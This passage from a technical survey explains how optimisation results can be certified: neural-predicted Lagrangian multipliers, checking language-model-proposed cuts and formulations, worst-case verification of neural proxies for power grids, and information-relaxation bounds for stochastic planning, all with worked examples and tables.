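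*Predicting Lagrangian Multipliers for Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Demelas, Le Roux and colleagues, 2023) solves the linear relaxation, then uses a neural network to adjust its multipliers. On network-design problems with 40 shipments, the linear bound was 13.0% below the best Lagrangian bound, and the neural network's bound was 2.1% below. On a harder set, the distance fell from 20.7% to 4.8%. Weak duality guarantees that these bounds are valid. The percentages measure distance to the best Lagrangian bound, so a plan's certified gap would also include the distance from that bound to the true optimum.

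The predictions for tours and constraint programs help a solver complete its search. Demelas and colleagues tested theirs as bounds and as starting points for methods that search for the best multipliers. In economic dispatch, predictions let the system skip the solver for almost every query. A similar system for a discrete problem would save time only if the relaxation's best bound were usually within the user's tolerance.

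### Valid bounds from an untrained network

*Neural Dual Bounds* (Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of finding the most probable combination of values for many related variables, such as the correct label for each part of an image. Tables score the possible values of small groups of variables, and the most probable combination has the highest total score. The method computes an upper bound on that score.

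Suppose two tables share a variable that is 0 or 1. The first table's scores for these values are 5 and 2, and the second's are 0 and 4. The totals are 5 and 6, so the maximum is 6. Adding the best score from each table gives an upper bound of 5 + 4 = 9, because the best scores may be for different values of the variable. Moving 3 points for the value 0 from the first table to the second changes the first table's scores to 2 and 2 and the second's to 3 and 4. The totals are unchanged, but the upper bound falls to 2 + 4 = 6. Moving 10 points instead would give a bound of 12, which is worse but still valid.

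The network predicts how many points to move between tables. Every point taken from one table is added to the other, so Vyas and colleagues could prove that every output gives a valid bound, even if the network is untrained. In tests with additional constraints, some multipliers reached 36, far outside the training range, and the predicted bounds became looser but remained valid.

Vyas and colleagues used the network's predictions as the starting point for a standard method that improves the bound in rounds. For 11 of the 15 models they tested from a 2022 competition, the bound after ten rounds was at least as good as the one from the usual start on every test input. For one image-labelling model, the average distance to the best bound was 0.38 instead of 1.88, while for one grid model it was 2.7 with either start. Both starts eventually lead to the same bound, so the network saves time only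 in the early rounds. That final bound can remain above the true maximum, except in special cases such as models whose tables connect without loops. A model with a different structure needs a newly trained network.

Some other systems estimate a gap or bound directly and calibrate the estimate on past examples. Clarke and Stellato (2026) do this in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, and *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) also describes such a system. These systems' guarantees hold with a chosen probability, so an individual bound can be wrong.

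### A certificate without a lower bound

In Chen, Zhang and Qian (2026), *Neural Certificate Pricing for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, the "certificate" is a structure that keeps a solution feasible, not a proof that it is optimal. A neural network predicts adjustments to the costs, and a conventional procedure uses them to build the solution. For paths through a graph, the certificate is an ordering of the points. A path that always moves forward in that order can't visit a point twice.

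Chen and colleagues prove that a solution with a consistent certificate is either feasible or a weighted average of feasible solutions. Its cost is therefore an upper bound on the minimum, like the cost of any feasible plan. They also prove that, near a suitable set of adjustments, small prediction errors have very little effect on the cost. But those adjustments may lead to a suboptimal solution, and measuring how far its cost is above the minimum requires knowing the minimum.

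Chen and colleagues trained their network to find low-cost solutions. On 60 assignment problems with known optima, it narrowed each item's choices to three machines, and a conventional solver then had five seconds to complete the assignment. The result was optimal in 52 cases, and the average excess over the optimum was 0.017%. On random graphs of 500 points where links can have negative costs, the average path cost was −395, compared with −259 for the best competing method. The exact method they tried could not handle graphs of this size, so a user would need a separate lower bound to find out how much lower the path cost could be.

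## Checking cuts and models written by AI

A badly predicted multiplier weakens a bound but leaves it valid. Language models can also propose new cuts or rewrite a problem's formulation (its variables, constraints and objective). A wrong cut or formulation can exclude the best plan and produce a "lower bound" above the true optimum.

The three-job example used the cut T ≥ 8, which is valid because one of the two machines must take at least two 4-hour jobs. Suppose a language model generalises it to every problem with more jobs than machines:

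T ≥ 2 × (length of the longest job)

This inequality holds whenever all the jobs are equally long, so it would pass any test on such problems. But in the earlier example with jobs of 4, 4, 2 and 2 hours, it gives T ≥ 8, although the optimum is 6. The planner's 8-hour schedule would therefore get a certified gap of zero.

Any schedule shorter than 8 hours would refute this cut, but a user who had one would already know that the planner's schedule was not optimal. Testing a cut on known solutions therefore works best on problems that don't need a new bound.

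Some cuts exclude feasible plans, yet the bound stays valid. The branch-and-bound proof for three jobs covered only schedules with job A on machine 1. This excludes half of the schedules, but swapping the machines in any excluded schedule gives an equally short one that remains. Such a cut needs a proof that it keeps at least one optimal plan.

### Cuts tested on two sample problems

Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP*, describe a system that evolves cuts for a whole class of problems. They first called it EvoCut and later SAGE. A language model proposes a family of inequalities, which must pass three tests:

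1. The code runs.
2. The stored solutions of two sample problems, each optimal to within 0.001%, satisfy the inequalities.
3. The inequalities exclude the relaxed solution of at least one sample.

The system then ranks the surviving families of cuts by how much they reduce a solver's gap on ten sample problems. With cuts from Gemini 3 Pro, the gap on new problems fell by an average of 15% to 62%, depending on the problem type. But these gaps apply to the original problem only if the cuts preserve its optimum. A false cut can also shrink the reported gap, so a high rank is not evidence that a family is valid.

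Yazdani and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cuts valid. They later checked them by running the solver without the cuts for 48 hours per problem. It proved an optimum for 287 of the 506 test problems, and the selected cuts excluded none of those optima. The largest average speedup, 5.5 times, was for pickups and deliveries with time windows, but the solver did not prove an optimum for any of those 165 problems. For these, they could check only that the bounds with the cuts did not exceed the cost of the best plans found without them. Those plans may cost more than the true optimum, so a bound that passed this test could still be too high.

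Removing a variable can have the same effect as a false cut. *EvoOpt-LLM* (2026) trains a language model to find variables that a solver can fix at zero, with an F1 score of about 0.56 on medium-sized linear programs. F1 combines the share of removals that are correct with the share of removable variables that the model finds, so either at least 44% of the removals are mistakes or the model misses at least 44% of the removable variables. The smaller problem's optimum is the objective value of a feasible plan, not a lower bound. To get a lower bound, a user would have to check the removed variables' reduced costs, as Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson did before they eliminated links.

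### Proofs that cover every instance

*FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) checked 43 of EvoCut's cuts and found five invalid. An AI agent translates two formulations into Lean, a proof assistant, and tries to prove that they are equivalent for every possible set of data. To test a cut, the system compares the formulation with and without it.

One of the invalid cuts for the traveling salesman problem is xᵢⱼ + xⱼᵢ ≤ 1, where the variables represent driving between two cities in opposite directions. This is the 1954 rule against return trips, and it fails only when there are just two cities, because the only tour is a return trip. Two other cuts wrongly exclude tours of three cities. These errors don't matter for real routes, but they show that a cut can depend on an unstated assumption.

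The other two invalid cuts are for a tiling puzzle. Each row and column of a square grid must have exactly one empty square, and the aim is to cover the rest with as few rectangular tiles as possible. One cut requires the square to the left of every empty square to be the bottom-right corner of a tile. One optimal solution for a 3 × 3 grid has its empty squares on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and uses four tiles. The cut excludes this solution because the tile to the left of the central empty square extends down to the bottom row. The mirror-image solution satisfies both cuts, so they don't change the minimum for this grid. Proving the same for every grid size would take a separate argument.

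Robbins and colleagues also examined eight pairs of formulations from an earlier project that used language models to rewrite problems, and four pairs were not equivalent. One of the four was an intentional relaxation. Another was a model for choosing disaster relief hubs. Suppose one hub is free to use but 2 hours from a region, another costs 1 but has no travel time, and the average travel time may not exceed 1 hour. If a single hub must serve the whole region, the minimum cost is 1. If the hubs can share the work, each can serve half of the region, for a cost of ½. A lower bound from the version with sharing is valid for the version without it, though loose. The bound of 1 from the version without sharing is false for the version with sharing, because the cost there can be as low as ½.

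On 54 harder pairs of formulations, an agent running Claude Opus 5 proved all 42 valid pairs and certified none of the 12 invalid ones, taking about seven minutes and $1.18 per pair. Comparing the two formulations' optimal values on one instance gave the right answer for 83% of the pairs but accepted all three invalid traveling salesman cuts. A failed proof attempt does not show that a cut is invalid, since agents running weaker models failed to prove some valid pairs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall accuracy was only 80%.

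Robbins and colleagues also asked Opus 5 for a verdict without a proof. It was right on every pair, in 14 seconds and for 5 cents on average. This is useful for screening, but the user has to trust the language model's judgment.

### Converting solutions in both directions

The checker in *RPX* compares an original problem with a rewritten one, both with all their numbers filled in. It accepts the rewritten problem if every solution of either one can be converted into a solution of the other with an objective value at least as good. The two optimal values must then be equal.

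In a small example, up to two units of a product must pass through two links in a row. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each unit delivered earns 2. Let q be the number of units, and let a and b be 1 if the first and second links are open and 0 otherwise. The original problem is:

minimise a + 2b − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2a and q ≤ 2b

An agent replaces the two opening decisions with a single decision z:

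minimise 3z − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2z

We convert an original solution by keeping q and setting z to 0 if q is 0 and to 1 otherwise. If q is at least 1, the constraint q ≤ 2a gives a ≥ ½, so a must be 1 because it is a whole number. The same argument shows that b is 1. Both links are therefore open at a cost of 3, which equals 3z. If q is 0, closing both links cannot raise the cost.

| Units | Open links | Original cost | z | New cost |
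|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Second | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Both | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Both | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Setting both a and b to z converts a solution of the new problem back into a solution of the original with the same cost. Both problems therefore have an optimal value of −1, even though the new one has fewer solutions.

Proving a lower bound requires only the first conversion. If every original solution has a counterpart in the new problem whose objective value is no higher, a lower bound for the new problem also holds for the original. The conversion back ensures that the new problem is not a looser relaxation and lets the user recover a plan. If the agent had mistakenly written q ≤ z, the new problem's minimum would be 0, which is above the true optimum of −1. The solution with two units would have no counterpart,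 so no valid certificate could exist.

For a larger test, an AI agent had up to 30 minutes to rewrite each of the 240 problems in a MIPLIB benchmark set. The checker accepted a certificate for every rewritten problem. On an Apple M5 computer, the median check took 0.312 seconds and the longest took 57.8 seconds. For one problem, the agent reduced the number of nonzero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331, and the check took 10.1 seconds. These times exclude writing the certificates, which was done separately after the agent had finished. The experiment shows that the format can handle large problems, but it did not measure how often an agent could produce both a rewrite and its proof unaided.

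The researchers also made invalid certificates by altering small valid ones in 49 ways, for example by omitting a variable or using an assumption outside the case where it held. The checker rejected all 12,544 of these, and it rejected all 240 certificates when they were paired with the wrong problems.

The user still has to trust:

- The code that reads the two problems and decodes the certificate.
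- The exact arithmetic.
- The implementation of the proof rules, including six special rules for reconstructing variables.
- The code that works out every condition the converted solution must meet and keeps the assumptions of different cases separate.

Nobody has yet formally verified the checker's 3,893 lines of code. Its certificate proves only that the two problems have the same optimal value, so certifying a plan requires a separate proof of the lower bound, such as a VIPR file for the rewritten problem. Each new set of data needs a new certificate, whereas a proof from Robbins and colleagues' system covers every set of data for the same formulation.

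*RPX* cites LLM4MIP, a project that used language models with conventional solvers to resolve 52 of 217 open MIPLIB problems, but does not describe how that project validated its results.

### From a written request to a formulation

An AI system can make an error while translating a user's request from ordinary language into a formulation, before there is a formulation to check. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark*, wrote descriptions of 223 real problems from MIPLIB and asked AI systems, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to recover the formulations. Typical accuracy was about 22%, compared with 36% to 94% on ten older benchmarks. Most of the older problems are far smaller, and some of their reference answers omit constraints or maximise what they should minimise.

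Many wrong formulations run without an error message. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports a test in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's formulations were feasible for the solver, but only 0.5% were correct. According to the survey, pure coding errors cause 21% to 31% of failures, so sending error messages back to the language model leaves most failures unfixed. The specially trained model in *EvoOpt-LLM* produced code that ran for 65.9% of requests and had the right meaning for 26.4%. *NLData2Opt* (2026) also found that more formulations ran than gave the correct objective value.

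One way to look for a missing constraint is to change a number in the request, such as a truck's capacity, and see whether the optimal cost changes. According to the survey, this approach raised Claude Opus's share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1%. The test can be inconclusive, because changing a capacity that no truck reaches has no effect even if the constraint is present.

Newer models may make fewer of these errors. In *FrontierOR* (2026), five strong models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, designed algorithms for 50 large problems, with and without being given the correct formulation. On one measure, having the formulation raised Fable 5's score by 9.2 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's by 7.6. The average fell by about one point, so recovering the formulation was probably not the models' main difficulty on those tasks.

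A checker that compares two formulations cannot detect an error in the first one, because it has no access to the request. In the two-link example, suppose the request allowed up to three units to pass, but the language model wrote a limit of two. The agent's rewrite would still be equivalent to the first formulation, so the checker would accept it. Both formulations would give a lower bound of −1, but sending three units costs 3 − 6 = −3, so −1 is not a valid lower bound for the problem in the request.

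Now suppose the second link can carry only one unit, but the first formulation allows two. The bound of −1 is still valid, because the formulation is a relaxation of the real problem, whose optimum is 0. But a plan that sends two units would pass the check and then fail in practice. Leaving out a rule makes the bound looser and can let an infeasible plan through. Adding a rule that doesn't exist or getting the costs wrong can make the bound false.

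A second person or model could write another formulation from the same request, and the user could check whether the two are equivalent. Li and colleagues used this kind of independent reconstruction, along with expert review, to validate their descriptions. If the formulations are not equivalent, at least one is wrong or the request is ambiguous. Equivalent formulations may still contain the same misunderstanding, so someone who knows the real problem has to review the formulation.

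## Bounding a trained network's error over all inputs

The certificates so far cover one plan for one set of data. Before installing a learned planner, an operator may want a guarantee for every input it could receive, for example that the dispatch costs at most 5% more than the optimum for any demand between 80% and 120% of normal. Testing can't establish this, but a trained neural network is a fixed formula, so a solver can treat the input as a decision variable and search for the input with the largest excess cost.

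The excess at any input the solver tries is a lower bound on the worst excess. A guarantee requires an upper bound, which comes from a relaxation of the neural network itself.

### One unit as four inequalities

Most of the neural networks in this research consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard way to write this as part of a mixed-integer program. Let h be the unit's output, and let a be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If z lies between −1 and 1, the constraints are:

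- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ a
- h ≤ z + 1 − a

If a is 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h to equal z. If a is 0, the constraints h ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0 force h to be 0. The solutions in which a is a whole number therefore reproduce the unit exactly. The variable a switches constraints on and off, as the order variable did in the scheduling model with the large constant M.

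The relaxation also allows a = ½, so at z = 0, h can be as high as ½, although the true output is 0. Across all values of a, the allowed points (z, h) fill a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The relaxation is exact for a unit whose input can't change sign, because that unit is always on or always off.

### How the slack grows and how to remove it

Suppose a neural network feeds the same z to two identical units and subtracts one output from the other, so the true difference is always 0. At z = 0, the relaxation allows one unit to output ½ and the other 0, so the difference can be anywhere from −½ to ½. If the next layer multiplies this difference by 4 and feeds it to another identical pair, the inputs to that pair range from −2 to 2. The triangle is now twice as large, and the difference can reach 1. Each further layer like this doubles the largest difference the relaxation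 allows. After ten layers, the relaxation allows an output of 256, while the real network outputs 0 for every input.

Branching can remove this slack. If we consider z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately, both units in the first pair are off in one case and on in the other. Their difference is 0 in both cases, and so are all the later differences. Most networks need many more splits. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that the bound for a new case is never looser than the bound for the case it came from. But a network with n undecided units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases, and the general problem is NP-complete.

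A cut can remove the slack without splitting. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the identical pair, the cut h₁ ≤ h₂ holds for every real input, but the relaxed solution with h₁ = ½ and h₂ = 0 violates it. The triangles don't imply this inequality because they constrain each unit separately.

Zhang and colleagues built a verifier that can use cuts linking units in any layers. It doesn't solve each linear program exactly. By weak duality, any suitable multipliers give a valid bound, and a GPU adjusts them to improve it. Meanwhile, the conventional solver CPLEX searches for cuts on ordinary processors with its own branching switched off. They tested the verifier on image classifiers, where the aim is to prove that no small change to an image can change its label. These are the averages over 100 proofs for each of three networks:

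| Network | Time without cuts | Time with cuts | Cases without cuts | Cases with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118.2 s | 4.1 s | 208,018 | 2,581 |
| Wide | 78.3 s | 3.0 s | 116,913 | 2,095 |
| Deep | 5.7 s | 3.9 s | 41 | 111 |

On a harder set of 30 properties, at most 27 could be true. The best entries in a 2021 competition proved 11, and Zhang and colleagues proved 23 with cuts.

### The worst excess over the optimum

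An image classifier's label is either stable or not, but a planner's excess depends on the optimum, which changes with the input. Let x be the input, f(x) the proxy's solution and c the cost. The worst excess is the maximum, over all allowed x, of

c(x, f(x)) − (the lowest c(x, y) among feasible solutions y).

This puts a minimisation inside a maximisation. An earlier method replaced the minimisation with algebraic conditions for optimality, which add many variables and work only for convex problems. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, instead let the solver choose any feasible y and maximise

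c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y).

This is a relaxation, because y no longer has to be optimal, but its maximum is the same. If y were not optimal for x, some other feasible solution would have a lower objective value, and using it instead of y would make the difference larger. So y must be optimal in any pair (x, y) that gives the maximum.

The earlier grid has two generators, one supplying up to 60 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour and the other up to 80 MW at $50. Suppose demand can be anywhere from 80 to 120 MW, and a proxy always splits it equally between them. At 80 MW, the proxy's dispatch costs $2,800 for an hour.

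| Comparison dispatch at 80 MW | Cost | Difference from the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 MW | $2,800 | $0 |
| 50 and 30 MW | $2,500 | $300 |
| 60 and 20 MW | $2,200 | $600 |

Because the solver maximizes the difference, it finds the optimal dispatch without a separate instruction. For a demand of D megawatts, the excess is 1,800 − 15D dollars. The worst case is $600, or 27%, at 80 MW, and the excess falls to zero at 120 MW.

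Chen and colleagues applied this formulation to proxies for economic dispatch on grids with 57 to 1,354 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). Total demand could rise or fall by up to a set percentage, and each customer's demand could vary by a further five percentage points. The mixed-integer program included both the neural network and the repair layer. They ran Gurobi for up to six hours on each problem.

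| Buses | Range of total demand | Time | Largest excess found | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | ±20% | 0.5 s | $3,837 | $3,837 |
| 118 | ±20% | 59 s | $69,109 | $69,109 |
| 300 | ±5% | 2.9 hours | $651,164 | $651,164 |
| 300 | ±20% | Unfinished | $582,808 | $9.29 million |
| 1,354 | ±20% | Unfinished | $578,732 | $235.79 million |

These amounts include penalties for overloaded lines. On the 300-bus grid, the ±20% range contains the ±5% range, so its worst excess must be at least the $651,164 found for ±5%. Gurobi found only $582,808 before time ran out. On the largest grid, the proved limit is about 400 times the largest excess found, and the true worst case could be anywhere between the two. The new formulation was up to three times as fast as the earlier one, but its linear relaxation was still too weak for the largest problems.

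Chen and colleagues also used a quicker search that starts from many inputs and repeatedly adjusts each one to increase the excess. It estimates the optimum using the multipliers from 50,000 solved problems. Changing the demand changes only b in Ax ≥ b, so multipliers computed for one demand still give a valid lower bound for another. On the 1,354-bus grid with a ±20% range, this search found an excess of $571,253 in 76 seconds, while Gurobi alone found $359,722 in six hours. But on the 118-bus grid with a ±10% range, it found only $5,449 when the true worst case was $68,556, so a search that finds no serious error is weak evidence that none exists.

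The same formulation works for discrete problems. Chen and colleagues tested a knapsack proxy that scores the items and packs them in order of score until the knapsack is full. The item values and the capacity could vary.

| Items | Variation | Time to prove the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±20% | 0.7 s |
| 50 | ±10% | 11 minutes |
| 50 | ±20% | Unfinished after 6 hours |
| 80 | ±5% | 1.7 hours |
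| 80 | ±10% | Unfinished after 6 hours |

For 80 items and a variation of ±20%, the solver still had a gap of 1,350% when it stopped. The gap measures how far the proof was from complete, not how much value the proxy could lose. Conventional solvers easily handle a single knapsack problem of this size, so the difficulty comes from covering all the inputs at once.

### Low averages and high worst cases

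This line of research found that proxies that exceed the optimum by less than 1% on average can exceed it by more than 100% on some inputs. Klamkin and colleagues credit the finding to Chen and colleagues and report the same pattern in other studies of grid proxies, including *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024).

The two figures are compatible because rare failures can have little effect on an average. If one input in 1,000 has an excess of 200% and the rest have 0.5%, the average is only 0.7%. Random tests may also miss the worst inputs. If an error occurs only when ten independent demands are all in the top tenth of their ranges, a random test input has a one in ten billion chance of meeting that condition.

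Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, found that the worst inputs were at the edges of the training range, as in the two-generator example. The proved worst cases were up to ten times as bad as those found by conventional testing. Training the network on a wider range of inputs than it would face in use made the worst cases less severe.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) went further in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* by including the worst case in the training objective. They used a more realistic, nonlinear model of the grid and measured how far the outputs violated its limits rather than how much they cost. During training, a fast relaxation computes an upper bound on each violation over the whole input range, and training lowers these bounds along with the ordinary errors. The table shows the largest violation of a generator's power limits,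 in multiples of a fixed base power, for networks that predict the voltage at every bus.

| Buses | Standard training: largest in 5,000 tests | Standard training: proved limit | Worst-case training: largest in 5,000 tests | Worst-case training: proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

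On the largest grid, worst-case training lowered the proved limit on violations by a factor of about 800 but barely changed the largest violation found in tests. The training may have removed rare errors that the tests missed, or it may mainly have made the network easier to analyse. Giraud and colleagues attribute much of the high limit for standard training to loose relaxations and a verifier that ran out of time. On the 57-bus grid, the true worst violation is between 0.10 and 68.89 for the standard network and between 0.30 and 0.73 for the network with worst-case training. Only the range for worst-case training is narrow enough to be useful, although that network did worse in the tests.

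The same method proved that no allowed input could overload a line on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, it reduced the proved limit on voltage violations from 53 times the base voltage to 0.35 times, but increased the network's training time from 20 hours to 28. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that even 0.35 may be too high for widespread use.

Researchers can also build a worst-case guarantee into a learned algorithm. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) describes how to train the settings of an optimisation method that improves its answer step by step. The training aims for good results on typical problems and for a guarantee that covers every problem in a chosen set after a fixed number of steps.

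### Planning with a learned model of the world

In some planning systems, the neural network predicts the effects of actions instead of choosing them. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (Wu, Say and Sanner, 2019) uses this approach for reservoir control, building heating and navigation, where exact equations are hard to write down. A reservoir, for instance, loses water to evaporation at a rate that depends on its volume and shape and the weather.

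Their planner, HD-MILP-Plan, works in two stages:

1. Train a ReLU network on recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Link one copy of the network for each time step, write all the copies as a mixed-integer program, and find the actions with the highest total reward.

Planning 20 steps with a network that has 100 undecided units would need 2,000 on-off variables. Wu and colleagues report that the method handles only moderate-sized problems. They also built a faster planner that adjusts the actions by gradient descent. Its plans were close to optimal on moderate-sized problems, but it provides no bound.

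Say, Sanner and Thiébaux (2019), in *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models*, tightened the relaxation with cuts on the reward. They assigned each unit one number for when it is on and another for when it is off, chosen so that the sum over all units is never less than the reward for that time step. Two optimization programs are solved in turn to find these numbers. The first computes candidate numbers, and the second finds the state and action that violate the inequality most. That case is added to the first program as a constraint, and the process repeats until no violation remains.

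The resulting inequality is valid at every time step, so it applies many times in a long plan. Suppose the reward at each step were the difference between the two identical units in the earlier example. The true total would be 0, but the relaxation could allow ½ per step, or 10 over 20 steps. A cut that limits the reward to 0 at each step would remove all this slack. Say and colleagues found in experiments that the time spent computing the numbers was worthwhile for long plans.

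The bound applies only to the learned model, however tight it is. If the network underestimates evaporation, a plan with a certified gap of zero could still empty the real reservoir. Extending the guarantee to the real world requires a limit on the model's error. Suppose the predicted total reward of every possible plan is within ε of its real reward. The best plan in the model then has a real reward at most 2ε below the best achievable, because the model may overestimate the chosen plan's reward by up to ε and underestimate the best plan's reward by up to ε.

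A low average error on test data does not provide such an ε, because ε must bound the error for every plan the solver could consider. The solver also favours plans whose rewards the model overestimates. Wu and colleagues warn that overfitting is a particular risk in planning because planners may explore states and actions very different from those in the training data.

### A guarantee in advance or a check on each answer

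Researchers disagree about whether users should rely on worst-case verification. Venzke and colleagues describe the lack of worst-case guarantees as a major barrier to using neural networks on power grids. Giraud and colleagues argue that some quantities need a guarantee more than others. An operator can cap a generator's output at its limit but can't do the same for voltages and line flows, which depend on the state of the whole grid.

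Klamkin and colleagues object that verification takes a lot of computation and leads to "overly pessimistic conclusions" about proxies that nearly always work well. They prefer their hybrid system, which checks each answer as it arrives and needs no analysis after training.

A worst-case figure can be pessimistic because the inputs that produce it are rare or because the bound is loose. The solver found an input that produces the $651,164 excess on the 300-bus grid, but such inputs may be very rare. The $235.79 million limit on the 1,354-bus grid may be far above the largest excess the proxy could produce. Better cuts and more computing time could lower that limit, but only a better proxy or a narrower range of inputs could lower the 300-bus figure.

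For economic dispatch, checking each answer seems better than proving an error bound in advance. On the largest grid that Klamkin and colleagues tested, the conventional solver averaged about 0.07 seconds of processor time per query, so replacing a bad answer takes little time. The check also remains valid for demands outside the training range, where the advance guarantee no longer applies.

A guarantee in advance is more useful when the solver is too slow to replace a bad answer before the deadline. Failures may also arrive together. If the worst inputs lie at the edges of the training range, a heatwave could push many queries there at once and overload the solver. But problems that take long to solve are often large or discrete, and the knapsack tests suggest that worst-case proofs are hardest to complete for these. Chen and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. An operator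 can search for bad inputs before installation, to find weaknesses that more training could fix, and compute a bound on every answer afterwards.

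## Statistical bounds when outcomes are uncertain

A certificate for a fixed plan assumes that every action has a known result. A shopkeeper who restocks each morning doesn't know what customers will buy that day, so they need a policy, a rule for choosing each action based on what is known at the time. A policy's cost depends on chance, so researchers compare policies by their average cost.

A simulator can estimate this average by running the policy on thousands of random scenarios, each a complete sequence of events such as one week of demand. The best policy has an average cost no higher than that of the policy tested, so the result is an estimated upper bound on the optimal average cost, and simulating more policies never gives a lower bound.

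### Charging for a view of the future

Relaxing the rule that decisions may not depend on future events turns each scenario into an ordinary deterministic problem, because the planner sees the whole scenario before acting. In every scenario, a policy that uses only the information available when it acts has a cost at least as high as the optimal solution to that problem. The average of these optimal costs is therefore a lower bound on the average cost of any such policy.

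This bound can be very loose. Suppose a player guesses the result of a fair coin flip, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong guess. Every policy that can't see the result in advance has an average penalty of 0.5. A clairvoyant player always guesses correctly and has a penalty of 0, so the lower bound is 0.

A penalty can cancel the advantage of foresight. The penalty adds k to the player's cost for a right guess and subtracts k for a wrong one. An honest player is right half the time, so these adjustments average to zero and the average cost is still 0.5. The clairvoyant player has a cost of k for a right guess and 1 − k for a wrong one, and chooses the guess with the lower cost.

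| k | Cost of a right guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

With k = 0.5, the bound equals the cost of an honest policy, which proves that no honest policy does better. The other values of k give weaker but valid bounds.

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, extended this argument to sequences of decisions under uncertainty in general. The penalty can depend on the actions and the scenario in any way, provided that its average is zero or less for every honest policy. Then, for any honest policy,

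average cost ≥ average (cost + penalty) ≥ the lowest average (cost + penalty) that any policy with the extra information can achieve.

The first step follows from the condition on the penalty. The second holds because a policy with extra information can ignore it, so the policies compared include those that don't use it. This is another form of weak duality, with the penalty serving as the multipliers. The extra information can also be partial, such as next month's prices but not next month's sales.

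Brown and colleagues also proved that there is always a penalty that makes the bound equal the optimal cost. One such penalty removes the effect of luck at each step. It adds the expected cost of the step and everything after it, assuming optimal decisions from then on, and subtracts what that cost turns out to be once the step's outcome is known. In the coin game, it adds 0.5 and subtracts the actual cost, which gives the charge and refund of 0.5.

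Computing this ideal penalty requires the optimal future costs, and knowing those would make a bound unnecessary. Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, recommend using approximate future costs. Any approximation gives a penalty that averages to zero for policies that cannot see the future, so a neural network could supply it. As with networks that predict multipliers, a poor prediction would loosen the bound but not invalidate it. However, the program that finds the clairvoyant's best actions must solve that problem exactly or return a valid lower bound on its optimal cost. If it returned suboptimal actions, their cost could push the average above the true optimum.

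### Restocking a shop for five periods

Brown and Smith tested several bounds on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A shop orders stock in five periods at $2 per unit. Holding an unsold unit for a period costs $1, and making a customer wait a period costs $9. At the end, leftover stock sells for $2 per unit. Average demand is 40 units in each of the first three periods and 2 units in each of the last two.

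A clairvoyant shop orders exactly what its customers will buy, so it never has leftover stock or waiting customers and pays only for the units it orders, an average of 124, or $248. To tighten this bound, Brown and Smith used a "smoothing" penalty, which replaces each period's actual holding or waiting cost with its expected value given earlier demand. The shop still knows all future demand, but knowing the current period's demand no longer lets it avoid that period's holding or waiting cost. Brown and Smith also computed a simpler version that lets the shop order negative quantities, in effect returning stock.

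The table compares two demand distributions with the same averages. At an average of 30 units, the standard deviation is about 5 units for Poisson demand and 31 for geometric demand. Each percentage is the gap between an optimal policy and the bound.

| Bound | Poisson demand | Geometric demand |
|---|---|---|
| Full foresight, no penalty | $248.00 (18.5%) | $248.00 (145%) |
| Smoothing, negative orders allowed | $287.84 (2.1%) | $538.99 (12.6%) |
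| Smoothing | $292.58 (0.5%) | $599.85 (1.2%) |
| Optimal cost | $293.94 | $607.14 |

The bound without a penalty is the same in both columns because demand variability doesn't affect a shop that knows future demand. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, describe this as a general limitation because knowing the future is often very valuable, so a bound that assumes this knowledge without penalizing it is weak.

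Revealing less of the future can also tighten the bound. In a second example, ordering costs and average demand changed at random. With geometric demand, full foresight gave a bound of 46.5% of the optimal cost. Revealing the future ordering costs and average demand, but not the actual sales, gave a bound of 98.6% without any penalty.

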